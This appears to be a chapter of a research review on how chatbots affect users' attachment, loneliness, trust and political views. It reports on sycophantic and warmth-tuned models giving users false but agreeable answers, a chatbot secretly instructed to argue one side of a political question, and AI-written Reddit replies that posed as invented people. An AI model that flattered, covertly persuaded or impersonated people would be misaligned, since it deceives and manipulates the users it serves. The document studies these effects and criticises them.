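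*Future You* shows that software can already build a talking persona from a person's own face and voice. It tested whether people felt closer to their future selves, but not whether such a persona could persuade them to buy a pension or change their vote. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a language model is more persuasive when its face is blended with the listener's, or when it copies the listener's movements, than when the same model has an ordinary face.

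## Experiments on attachment, reliance and trust

Most people in the avatar experiments spent only a few minutes with an avatar, and attachment usually takes longer to form. Researchers therefore study attachment by asking volunteers to talk to the same chatbot for days or weeks. These trials mostly use text. One compared text with speech, but none isolated the effect of adding a face or involved virtual influencers.

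### Making a chatbot friendlier or colder

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative of these trials, because the researchers could change how friendly a chatbot was while leaving its other abilities largely intact. They used Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta lets anyone download, so they could alter its internal workings.

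Each layer of a language model turns the text into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. The researchers looked for a steering vector, another list of numbers that would make the model friendlier when added to the activations. They assembled about 16,000 examples, each pairing a friendly reply with a formal reply to the same message. Software then adjusted the vector until adding it at one layer made the friendly replies more probable and subtracting it made the formal ones more probable.

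A multiplier, λ, sets the strength:

new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

Suppose a layer produced only three numbers, (2, −1, 4), and the vector was (0.4, 1, −0.2). With λ at 0.5, the next layer would receive (2.2, −0.5, 3.9), and the reply would be friendlier. With λ at −0.5, it would receive (1.8, −1.5, 4.1), and the reply would be colder. Real models use thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

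The researchers used "friendly" to mean relationship-seeking. The friendlier versions joked, expressed feelings, claimed experiences they could not have had, and acted as if they were invested in the user. Written instructions could produce similar behaviour, but users can persuade a chatbot to abandon its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, the steered model hardly changed, while models given written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale.

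In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one of five versions, with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss emotional topics or British policy, with a chatbot that did or didn't remember earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered more questions a month later. The researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two trials, so comparisons between them are weaker evidence than comparisons within each.

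### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each conversation how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. They measured wanting mainly by how sad people felt each week that their conversations had finished.

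The table shows how much higher people scored with the friendlier versions (λ above zero) than with the colder ones (λ below zero). All scales run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Feeling that it understood them | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations had finished | +6.0 |
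| Relying on it between sessions | +2.7 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |

In the first session, people found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The friendlier versions had become slightly less engaging and the colder ones slightly more so, at about the same rate. Sadness at parting rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and it rose faster with the friendlier versions. The feeling of being understood, which ought to deepen in a healthy friendship, declined in all groups, and faster with the friendlier versions.

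Kirk and colleagues see this as an early sign of dependence, because people wanted the friendlier chatbots more while enjoying them less. Their interpretation is plausible, but most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. The sadness may therefore reflect that coming loss more than a craving that had built up all month.

The researchers also classified people by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell. We can infer little from this figure alone, since random changes would put a quarter of people in each of the four categories. The differences between groups are more informative. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a friendlier version rather than a colder one. The figure was one in 11 when the researchers compared people who discussed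 emotional topics with a friendlier version against people who discussed policy with a colder one. The classification doesn't account for the size of each change, so it isn't a diagnosis of addiction.

Because people can say they are sad without acting on it, the researchers also tested behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. Pay was fixed, so those who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money. Of those who had talked to it for a month, 44% said goodbye, and their average sadness score was 66, compared with 36 among those who left. Some of this is probably politeness, which people also showed towards computers in Nass and Reeves's experiments. But the odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session. Goodbye rates did not clearly differ on average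 between friendlier and colder versions, partly because people often said goodbye to the coldest version too.

Talking to friendlier versions of the AI for a month had no detectable benefit for emotional health (wellbeing, anxiety and depression) compared with talking to colder versions. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.05 either way. Friendliness had no clear effect on loneliness or social connection either. People felt slightly better straight after talking to the friendlier versions, but this advantage faded. Those who discussed their emotions for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Comparison with people who had only one session suggests that the emotional conversations failed to help rather than caused harm.

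Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at moderate friendliness, around λ = 0.5, and were lower at λ = 1. Perhaps a machine that claims too much feeling puts people off.

The peak matters because commercial models seem to be moving towards it. The researchers gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, and had GPT-4.1 rate how relationship-seeking the replies were on a scale of 1 to 10. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year, and the typical 2025 model was about as friendly as the steered one at λ = 0.28. The scores are another model's ratings of single replies, so they are only a rough guide to how the models behave over a month.

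Friendliness also changed what people believed about AI in general. After four weeks, people who used friendlier chatbots rated AI systems 11 points higher for seeming conscious and 4.9 points higher for actually being conscious, although most people still thought AI systems were not conscious. A single session had no detectable effect on whether people thought AI was actually conscious. The chatbots had not argued that AI is conscious, so repeated contact can apparently shift a belief without any attempt to persuade.

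### Four weeks of text and voice

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI report a trial in which they asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. A third typed, a third talked to a neutral, professional voice, and a third talked to a more expressive one. Within each group, some people discussed personal topics, some discussed impersonal ones, and some discussed whatever they liked.

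After four weeks, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the researchers could not tell whether it caused either change. They note that holidays or the season could have caused the changes.

The differences between the assigned groups were small. After adjusting for time spent talking, people who used either voice ended up less lonely than those who typed, by 0.03 or 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4, or about 0.05 standard deviations. Those who used the expressive voice were also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who typed, by 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Text conversations contained more signs of emotion and more personal disclosure, possibly because people can type in private. A more human-sounding chatbot therefore doesn't automatically create more attachment, which is a reason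 to be cautious about assuming that an avatar will.

Press reports and policy debates more often cite the correlation with heavy use. People who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more. To find out whether heavy use does harm, researchers would have to assign some people to use the chatbot more than others.

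Participants in the trial used the AI for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. More than 70% had never used a companion app. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who spend whole evenings with a companion they chose.

### Loneliness

Some experiments have found that chatbots relieve loneliness, and others have found that they don't. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers often measured different things.

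In experiments that De Freitas ran with other colleagues, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness more than writing in a journal or doing nothing, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Feeling heard seemed to explain most of the benefit. During a week of use, the relief returned each day but did not build up.

Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, tested whether daily contact with a peer or a chatbot would reduce loneliness over two weeks. The participants were 296 first-semester university students, chosen at a time when many people are lonely. Each day they either texted a randomly chosen first-year student, talked to a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted another student, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than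 Talking to a Chatbot*. Talking to Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing in the journal did.

*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the University of British Columbia's account of the study, reports that the chatbot, Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners and that students felt less negative after talking to it than after journaling. However, students were more likely to offer support in return when their partner was a person. Li suggests that people need to feel they matter to someone, and that a chatbot can't give them this because it has no needs.

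De Freitas objects that the student pairs had briefly met in person and that it isn't clear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The first objection seems more serious, since a student who has met someone and texted them for two weeks has gained an acquaintance on campus as well as a conversation, and that acquaintance may be what a lonely student needs.

Other trials differ in what they compared the chatbot with. De Freitas cites a six-week trial in which students with a wellness-oriented AI companion became less lonely than students who received nothing, and felt more connected to their university. People who know they have received help often report feeling better, so comparing a chatbot with nothing can make it look more effective than it is. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) used a more demanding comparison. It assigned some people to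 talk to Replika and others to play word games such as Wordle for 21 days, and found no clear effect on loneliness.

Short and long trials disagree mostly because the short ones measure how people feel straight after a conversation, while the long ones measure how lonely they have been in general. A chatbot can improve someone's mood after a conversation without changing how lonely they are overall. The long trials also used different comparison groups and different types of chatbot, including wellness coaches, general assistants and friends. None lasted longer than six weeks. Research over a year or so, such as *Living with AI Companions* (2026), follows people who had already chosen to use a companion, so it can't separate the companion's effects from the circumstances that led them to it.

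Most participants in these trials were not especially isolated either. First-year students are surrounded by potential friends. Li's supervisor, Elizabeth Dunn, points out that an elderly person who rarely leaves home has fewer and might benefit more from a chatbot.

### Flattery

Researchers use "sycophancy" for a chatbot's tendency to affirm whatever the user thinks or wants to hear. A sycophantic chatbot could harm people's judgement and still be the one they prefer.

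Sycophantic chatbots have influenced people's attitudes in experiments with single conversations. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with chatbots. People who talked to a sycophantic one were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Steve Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots made people's political views more extreme.

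In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot asked it for personal advice 12 times over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where flattery might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

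People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it, and this feeling grew over the three weeks even though the chatbot had no memory between sessions. They also said they were more likely to act on its advice. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did.

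The difference was 0.20 standard deviations, on a measure the researchers had planned in advance but labelled exploratory. They attribute it to people judging their friends against the chatbot. People in the neutral group felt more understood by humans than by the AI by 0.56 points, but this gap was only 0.13 in the sycophantic group. In another of the team's experiments, people who had just talked to a sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend or relative understand the same problem.

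After three weeks, people in the sycophantic group were no less intellectually humble than those in the neutral group, and no more certain of their views. The single-conversation experiments found more damage to judgement, perhaps because they compared sycophantic chatbots with a different kind of chatbot. Comparing a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, which neither agrees nor disagrees, isolates the effect of praise. If the other chatbot questions the user's view, the difference also includes the benefit of hearing an objection.

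Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to all three chatbots, without labels, and choose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best or was easy to talk to, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting users choose a personality will therefore not solve the problem by itself. Training on users' approval, which helped make GPT-4o too flattering, would probably also favour the friendliness that wore off in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

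### Warmth and accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a warm manner changes only the tone of a model's answers, which could be harmless, or their content too. They took real conversations between people and chatbots, used software to rewrite the chatbots' replies in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, on the rewritten conversations. They compared the warm models with the originals on general knowledge, medical questions, common misconceptions and requests for disinformation.

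The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In one of the researchers' illustrations, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathizes and agrees. The 7.4-point average is below the range of 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract and is probably a better guide to the typical effect.

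The researchers ruled out several other explanations. They trained three of the models on replies in a cold style, and these were about as accurate as the originals or better, so retraining alone was not the cause. Warm models wrote shorter answers, but this explained little of the gap. Except for the smallest, the warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who checked only those tests would miss the problem.

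The link probably comes from human conversation, where people soften bad news and avoid contradicting someone who is upset. A model that learns to sound kind from human writing may also learn to tell white lies. Kirk and colleagues found a similar pattern in their steered model, which gave sycophantic answers 37% of the time at its coldest setting and 89% at its warmest. The most extreme settings were outside the range they used with participants.

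These tests used models rather than people, so nobody acted on a wrong medical answer. They are still relevant to trust because a sad person who turns to a warm chatbot for comfort may get less accurate information than someone who asks a colder one the same question. The results for the cold-trained models suggest that developers can change a model's style without making it less accurate. Whether they can make a model both warm and accurate is an engineering problem, and newer models have been released since this experiment.

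### Chatbots that remember

Many companies now give chatbots personal information about users, such as their job, family and recent arguments, either by storing earlier conversations or by asking users to describe themselves. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google DeepMind, compared the two methods over five days. Each day, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes asking a chatbot for advice about their relationships. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier sessions, another's received a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in, and a third's received no information about them.

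People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot each day, and rated it as more competent and useful. Personalisation had no detectable effect on any of these changes, although people clearly noticed it. Kirk and colleagues also found that memory had little effect on liking or attachment over four weeks, though it made people see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend. In their trial, even people whose chatbot had no memory thought the friendlier versions were more personalised than the colder ones.

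After the first session, people with either kind of personalised chatbot were less inclined to follow its advice than people with the ordinary one, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people found it presumptuous for a chatbot to seem to know them so soon. By the fifth day, the gap had mostly closed for the group whose chatbot had their questionnaire answers. The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember in the first session, so its instructions to personalise must have caused that group's initial difference.

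People also shared more personal details as the days went by, and the increase was steeper when the chatbot remembered. The people whose chatbot remembered did not report disclosing more than the other groups, so they may not have noticed. A company that stores conversations could therefore learn more from its users than they realise.

To test overreliance, the researchers asked participants to think of unusual uses for a household object, and had the chatbot suggest some that were impossible. People with personalised chatbots accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than other participants. The memory group accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but this result was exploratory and needs repeating.

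After five days, people who used the ordinary chatbot or the one with memory said they were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than at the start. The questionnaire group did not show the same decline with friends and experts. Perhaps a chatbot that draws on a file of facts seems more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend. Because everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show that the chatbot caused the decline. Five days is also too short to build up the history that a companion app might hold.

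### Does attachment make people easier to persuade?

Many warnings about AI companions assume that a chatbot can more easily persuade people who feel close to it. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly, by randomly making some people more attached to a chatbot than others and then measuring how much it changed their minds.

Kirk and colleagues may already have the data. Each week, their participants also talked with the chatbot about moral dilemmas and about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. The researchers planned the analysis in advance and kept the results for a separate paper, which does not yet seem to have appeared. The only hint in their published results is that reliance, which included acting on the chatbot's advice, was 2.7 points higher with the friendlier versions, a much smaller difference than the one in how understood people felt.

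Other evidence comes from single sessions. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), a chatbot asked people to donate to charity, and donations were €1 larger for each extra point of closeness people felt to it. This is only a correlation, since warm-hearted people may both feel closer to chatbots and give more. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki, 2025), participants talked with two AI agents, one of which tried to persuade both the participant and the other agent. Participants' attitudes changed most when the other agent gave in and the conversation had begun with an icebreaker. Getting acquainted may have helped, but a few minutes of small talk doesn't amount to attachment.

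In one experiment, however, warmth and tailoring each made an AI assistant less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people to decide on a budget for flood defences in an invented city. Participants first read the experts' recommendation and then talked to an AI assistant that argued against it. The assistant either used greetings, praise and emojis, explained things in terms of the participant's job or hobbies, did both, or did neither. The assistant that did neither was the most persuasive, and combining warmth with tailoring did not improve on it.

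People who trusted the assistant more were more likely to change their minds, but warmth did not work by raising trust. Most of those who had approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation, whichever assistant they had. Yazan and colleagues tested tone rather than attachment, and praise and emojis may seem insincere from a stranger but not from a familiar companion. Their results still undermine the assumption that friendlier assistants are always more persuasive.

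Chatbots may be able to influence people who aren't attached to them. Akbulut and colleagues cite research in which people reported following an AI's advice about their health, careers and relationships after a single 20-minute conversation. The large political effects in earlier experiments also came from chatbots that people had only just started using. Attachment might matter more for claims people can't easily check, or for requests they would refuse from a stranger. It could also keep people talking for longer, giving the chatbot more opportunities to persuade them.

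Existing trials do not establish whether feeling attached to a chatbot makes people easier to persuade. Velez and colleagues had a chatbot argue covertly with its users for eight weeks, but did not experimentally vary how close users felt to it. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), participants who received guilt-inducing farewells had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes, so De Freitas's prediction that attachment would strengthen such tactics remains untested.

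A direct test of whether attachment makes people easier to persuade could begin as Kirk and colleagues' trial did, with some people talking to a friendly chatbot for a month and others to a colder one. Both chatbots would then have to make the same argument in the same words, because otherwise the friendlier chatbot's style might explain a difference in persuasion. Some people in each group would instead hear the argument from an unfamiliar chatbot. If attachment does make people easier to persuade, the familiar chatbot should have a larger advantage over the unfamiliar one in the group that used the friendly version.

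## Field experiments in ordinary use

In the trials of attachment, as in most experiments on persuasion, researchers decided how often people talked to a chatbot and usually chose the topic. In a field experiment, people use a chatbot, a forum or a social media feed much as they normally would, while researchers change something in the background. These experiments are rare because they are expensive and often involve hiding something from people. Velez and colleagues ran the most thorough one, with a text chatbot. Others have tested virtual influencers in advertising and planted AI-written comments on Reddit. Nobody appears to have published a field experiment with an adaptive avatar.

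### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that to be persuaded, a person must first receive a message (come across it and take it in) and then accept it. A campaign's overall effect depends on both steps, so a feed that slightly shifts many people's views can matter as much as a chatbot that greatly shifts the views of a few.

Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that making AI persuasive has turned out to be easier than getting people's attention. Paid experiments don't test whether a message would get attention, because participants have to read it to earn their money.

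Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to estimate the combined cost of both steps. In their first experiment, 5,198 Americans talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, watched a three-minute video of a teacher, or watched something unrelated. The chatbot and the teacher both argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. Each raised support for this by about 13 percentage points at first and by about 5 points five weeks later.

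To estimate the video's cost per extra supporter, the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of its effect would remain if it ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, which gives a lasting effect of 0.05 points, or one extra supporter for every 2,000 viewers. At $50 per thousand views, each extra supporter would cost $100.

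The researchers tried three ways of getting people to talk to the chatbot. They divided the cost of each conversation by 0.05, the lasting effect in the experiment.

| Recruitment method | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram advertisements inviting people to chat | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment for chatting | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, the paid research website | $2.39 | $48 |

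*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the 2026 journal version puts the range at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter. A "persuaded voter" here means one more supporter of the tuition policy, not one more vote for a candidate.

These figures don't show that chatbots are cheaper than advertisements. The researchers acknowledge that they cut the video's effect by 99% to allow for real-life conditions but did not cut the chatbot's. If they had used the experts' median answer, the video would have had a lasting effect of 5 × 0.14 = 0.7 points, and each persuaded voter would have cost $0.05 ÷ 0.007, or about $7. However, the three-minute video is longer than most advertisements and may have been more persuasive.

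The chatbot was also old. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on 12,988 people. Conversations about the tuition policy raised support by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The study measured opinions only straight after the conversation. If the lasting effect has grown in proportion to the immediate one, a persuaded voter now costs about a third less than in the table.

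But a better model does little to increase the number of people willing to talk to it. The advertisement offering $1 reached 8,253 people, and only 73 of them (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would produce about 57,000 persuaded voters. Recruiting through Prolific would produce about 5,500, because it has only about 110,000 active users in the United States.

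### A chatbot with a hidden agenda

A company that runs a popular chatbot can reach millions of people without paying for their attention. It could secretly try to influence them by adding a line to the chatbot's standing instructions. Velez and colleagues tested how well this would work by building their own chatbot service and recruiting people to use it.

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The chatbot service could search the web, read files and hold spoken conversations, and participants could choose between DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Those who already used another chatbot could ask that chatbot to summarize their preferences and bring the summary to the new service. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do ordinary tasks with the service, such as planning a trip, so that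 they would get used to it. Average trust in the service rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups for eight weeks:

- In the covert group (1,422 people), the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone with no conditions.
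- In the control group (1,106 people), the chatbot had no such instruction.
- In the overt group (632 people), the chatbot was the same as in the control group, but during the final survey people had one conversation with a second chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The researchers chose universal basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it is easy to connect with everyday subjects such as jobs, taxes and automation. The chatbot had a hidden instruction to wait for a natural opening and add one or two sentences of argument, at most once in a conversation. Another model checked the replies and deleted the closing paragraph if the argument there seemed forced. All participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

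After eight weeks, the covert arguments had moved views by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, with a plausible range from zero to 0.069. The single overt conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers estimated that if one survey question, about paying every adult citizen $1,500 a month, had been a referendum, the overt conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points. The covert arguments would have shifted it by 1 point, which could be due to chance. Weekly surveys showed no sign of an effect building up.

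### Why the covert arguments did so little

Many people in the covert group never saw an argument. After five weeks, universal basic income had come up for only a third of them, although the researchers had expected it to come up for nearly everyone. They therefore gave all three groups a daily economics story and a list of suggested topics about money and the economy. By the end, the chatbot had mentioned universal basic income at least once to 60% of the covert group. At the earlier pace, reaching 60% would have taken another 11 weeks.

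The figure of 0.034 is an intent-to-treat effect, and the researchers corrected it for exposure in the same way as in the tram example. Being in the covert group raised the share of people whose chatbot argued its assigned side at least once by 51 percentage points. (This is lower than 60% because the chatbot sometimes mentioned the policy without clearly taking that side.) If the instruction had no effect on anyone else, the effect on those who did get an argument was:

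0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. Getting more of the arguments also didn't seem to increase the effect. The researchers used people's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how often each person would give the chatbot a chance to persuade them. The third with the most predicted chances later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the first group's views did not move further than the second's.

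Part of the gap may be due to the effect fading over time. The overt group answered the questions straight after their conversation, whereas people in the covert group might have seen the argument weeks earlier. Among people in the covert group who had a conversation with an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, the corrected effect was 0.14 standard deviations, about two fifths of the overt effect. This comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers thought of it after seeing the data, and because people's own choice of topics determined who was included.

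The covert arguments were also short. The sentences that named universal basic income totalled 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in a typical overt one. The single-session experiments found that chatbots persuade people largely by giving them a lot of information, and a chatbot can't fit much into an aside during a chat about a household budget.

An earlier test on the same service supports this explanation. During the four weeks of familiarisation, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It had a hidden instruction to argue to half of them that social media is good for mental health, and it gave the rest a balanced account. The hidden instruction moved views by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times as far as the covert arguments about universal basic income. The effect was 0.10 three weeks later and had almost disappeared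 after nine. The two tests covered different topics and the researchers had not preregistered this one, but it suggests that a chatbot can persuade people while its aim is hidden, as long as they spend time on the topic.

Both models could change people's views in a single conversation. In an experiment on Prolific, 1,000 people either discussed universal basic income with one of the models or had a chat about something else. DeepSeek moved views of the policy by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude moved them by 0.82.

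### What users noticed

The covert group agreed more than the control group that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and that it felt biased (by 0.12). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (both by 0.11). These differences are small, slightly over a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, but the hidden instruction affected people's opinion of the chatbot more than their opinion of the policy.

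People's behavior did not match what they said about leaving. Over the eight weeks, the covert group sent about as many messages as the others and trusted the service about as much. However, they were paid to use it, and unpaid users might have been quicker to leave.

A company that wanted a larger effect could make its chatbot argue harder, but users would probably like that less. Velez and colleagues took 437 real opening messages from the covert group, generated new replies to them under the overt instruction, and had software trained on human preferences score both sets. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. People in the overt group were far more likely to say that their chatbot was trying to persuade them, by 1.55 standard deviations, yet their views still moved ten times as far as those of the covert group.

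The experiment's covert arguments moved people who had trusted the service beforehand by 0.060 standard deviations, and those who had not by 0.021. This difference is larger than the average effect for the whole group but could easily be due to chance, so the experiment was too imprecise to settle whether a trusted chatbot is more persuasive.

### Would a real company do better or worse?

Velez and colleagues list reasons why their result could be too high and others why it could be too low. Covert persuasion was easier in the experiment than usual because people's views on the issue are easy to change, the payments kept participants talking, and the added news stories steered them towards economics. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and economic problems in 1.8%. Only about 0.7% concerned the 2026 midterm elections, even though they were weeks away, and AI companies'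 own records also show little political use. The researchers expect a smaller effect on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election.

A determined company could also go further than the researchers did by training its model to persuade rather than relying on an instruction, choosing slanted sources when the chatbot searches the web, or steering users to the left or right on every subject. Its users might have relied on the chatbot for years instead of a month, and they wouldn't know they were in a study. Even the estimated 1-point shift, if real, could decide a close vote. The researchers cancelled a planned follow-up survey because the first result was so small, so it is unknown how long such a shift would last.

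The result is evidence that adding brief asides about one political issue to unrelated conversations is a poor way to change minds. It applies more to politics than to companion apps or shopping.

### Virtual influencers in real advertisements

Advertisers on social media also have to get a message across to people who are usually scrolling past. Wang, Jung and Bapna tested virtual influencers under these conditions in *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness*, a field experiment with more than 1.8 million consumers. They varied how human the influencer looked and whether consumers were told it was AI.

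More human-looking influencers got more engagement. Disclosure reduced both clicks on the link and the number of people who played at least three seconds of the video, particularly when the influencer looked very realistic. In a separate online experiment, the researchers traced this effect to violated expectations, as people who had assumed the influencer was a person felt let down. Among consumers who had dealt with virtual influencers before, realistic influencers with a disclosure instead got more engagement than less human-looking ones. The negative effect of disclosure may shrink as virtual influencers become familiar, although people with that experience may have liked them more from the start.

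These records of what people did are a useful addition to the questionnaires used in most research on virtual influencers, but they mostly concern the first of Zaller's two steps. A three-second play shows that a person paused, which could be because they were interested, confused or scrolling slowly. A click shows that they were curious enough to look further. Neither shows that they believed the influencer, liked the brand or bought anything.

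A disclosure could reduce clicks without reducing sales. Suppose 100,000 people see an advertisement without a disclosure, and 1,000 click and 20 buy. Another 100,000 see it with a disclosure, and 800 click and 20 buy. Clicks have fallen by a fifth but sales have not changed, because the disclosure put off only people who were curious about the woman in the video and had no interest in the shampoo. If only 16 people in the second group had bought, sales would also have fallen by a fifth, but the click figures would be the same.

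With 1.8 million people in the experiment, researchers can detect differences far too small to matter to an advertiser or a regulator, so a statistically significant result is not necessarily a large one.

### Secret bots on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, even partly, they award its author a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used AI to write replies there and posted them from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary members.

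Their own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the method. The researchers randomly assigned each new post to one of three kinds of AI reply. The generic kind used only the post itself. For the personalised kind, a language model first inferred the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. For the third kind, the researchers trained a model on replies that had won deltas, to match the forum's style. For each reply, the software generated 16 drafts, another model chose the best through a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner after a delay, typically of about 15 minutes. A researcher checked every reply for harmful content.

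The personalised replies won deltas 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and the ones in the forum's style 9%. Human replies won them 3% of the time, so the researchers claimed that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. They also reported that no forum member suggested the replies came from AI.

The comparison among the three kinds of AI reply is sounder because the researchers assigned them to posts at random. Like the political experiments, it showed no clear benefit from personal data. The comparison with humans is much weaker because the human figure covers everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who wrote a hasty sentence, whereas each AI reply was the best of 16 drafts. The researchers also analysed only 478 of the 1,061 posts they replied to, because the people who posted the rest had deleted them, and leaving those out could have raised or lowered the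 rates.

A delta is also quite different from an attitude score. People give it publicly, as a courtesy, in a forum where they have asked for counterarguments, and it can mean anything from "you changed my mind" to "that's an interesting point." Nobody asked these people weeks later what they believed. They had also come looking for an argument, so there was no need to get them onto the subject, which is where the covert chatbot failed.

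Some of the replies were also lies, written by accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). A reader who changes their mind because of a survivor's testimony has reason to feel manipulated when they learn that the survivor was invented. The published rates don't separate deltas awarded for such stories from those awarded for arguments, so they are a poor measure of persuasion in the strict sense.

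### Why the results went unpublished

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it had ended, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Reddit's chief lawyer called it "improper and highly unethical", as reported in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

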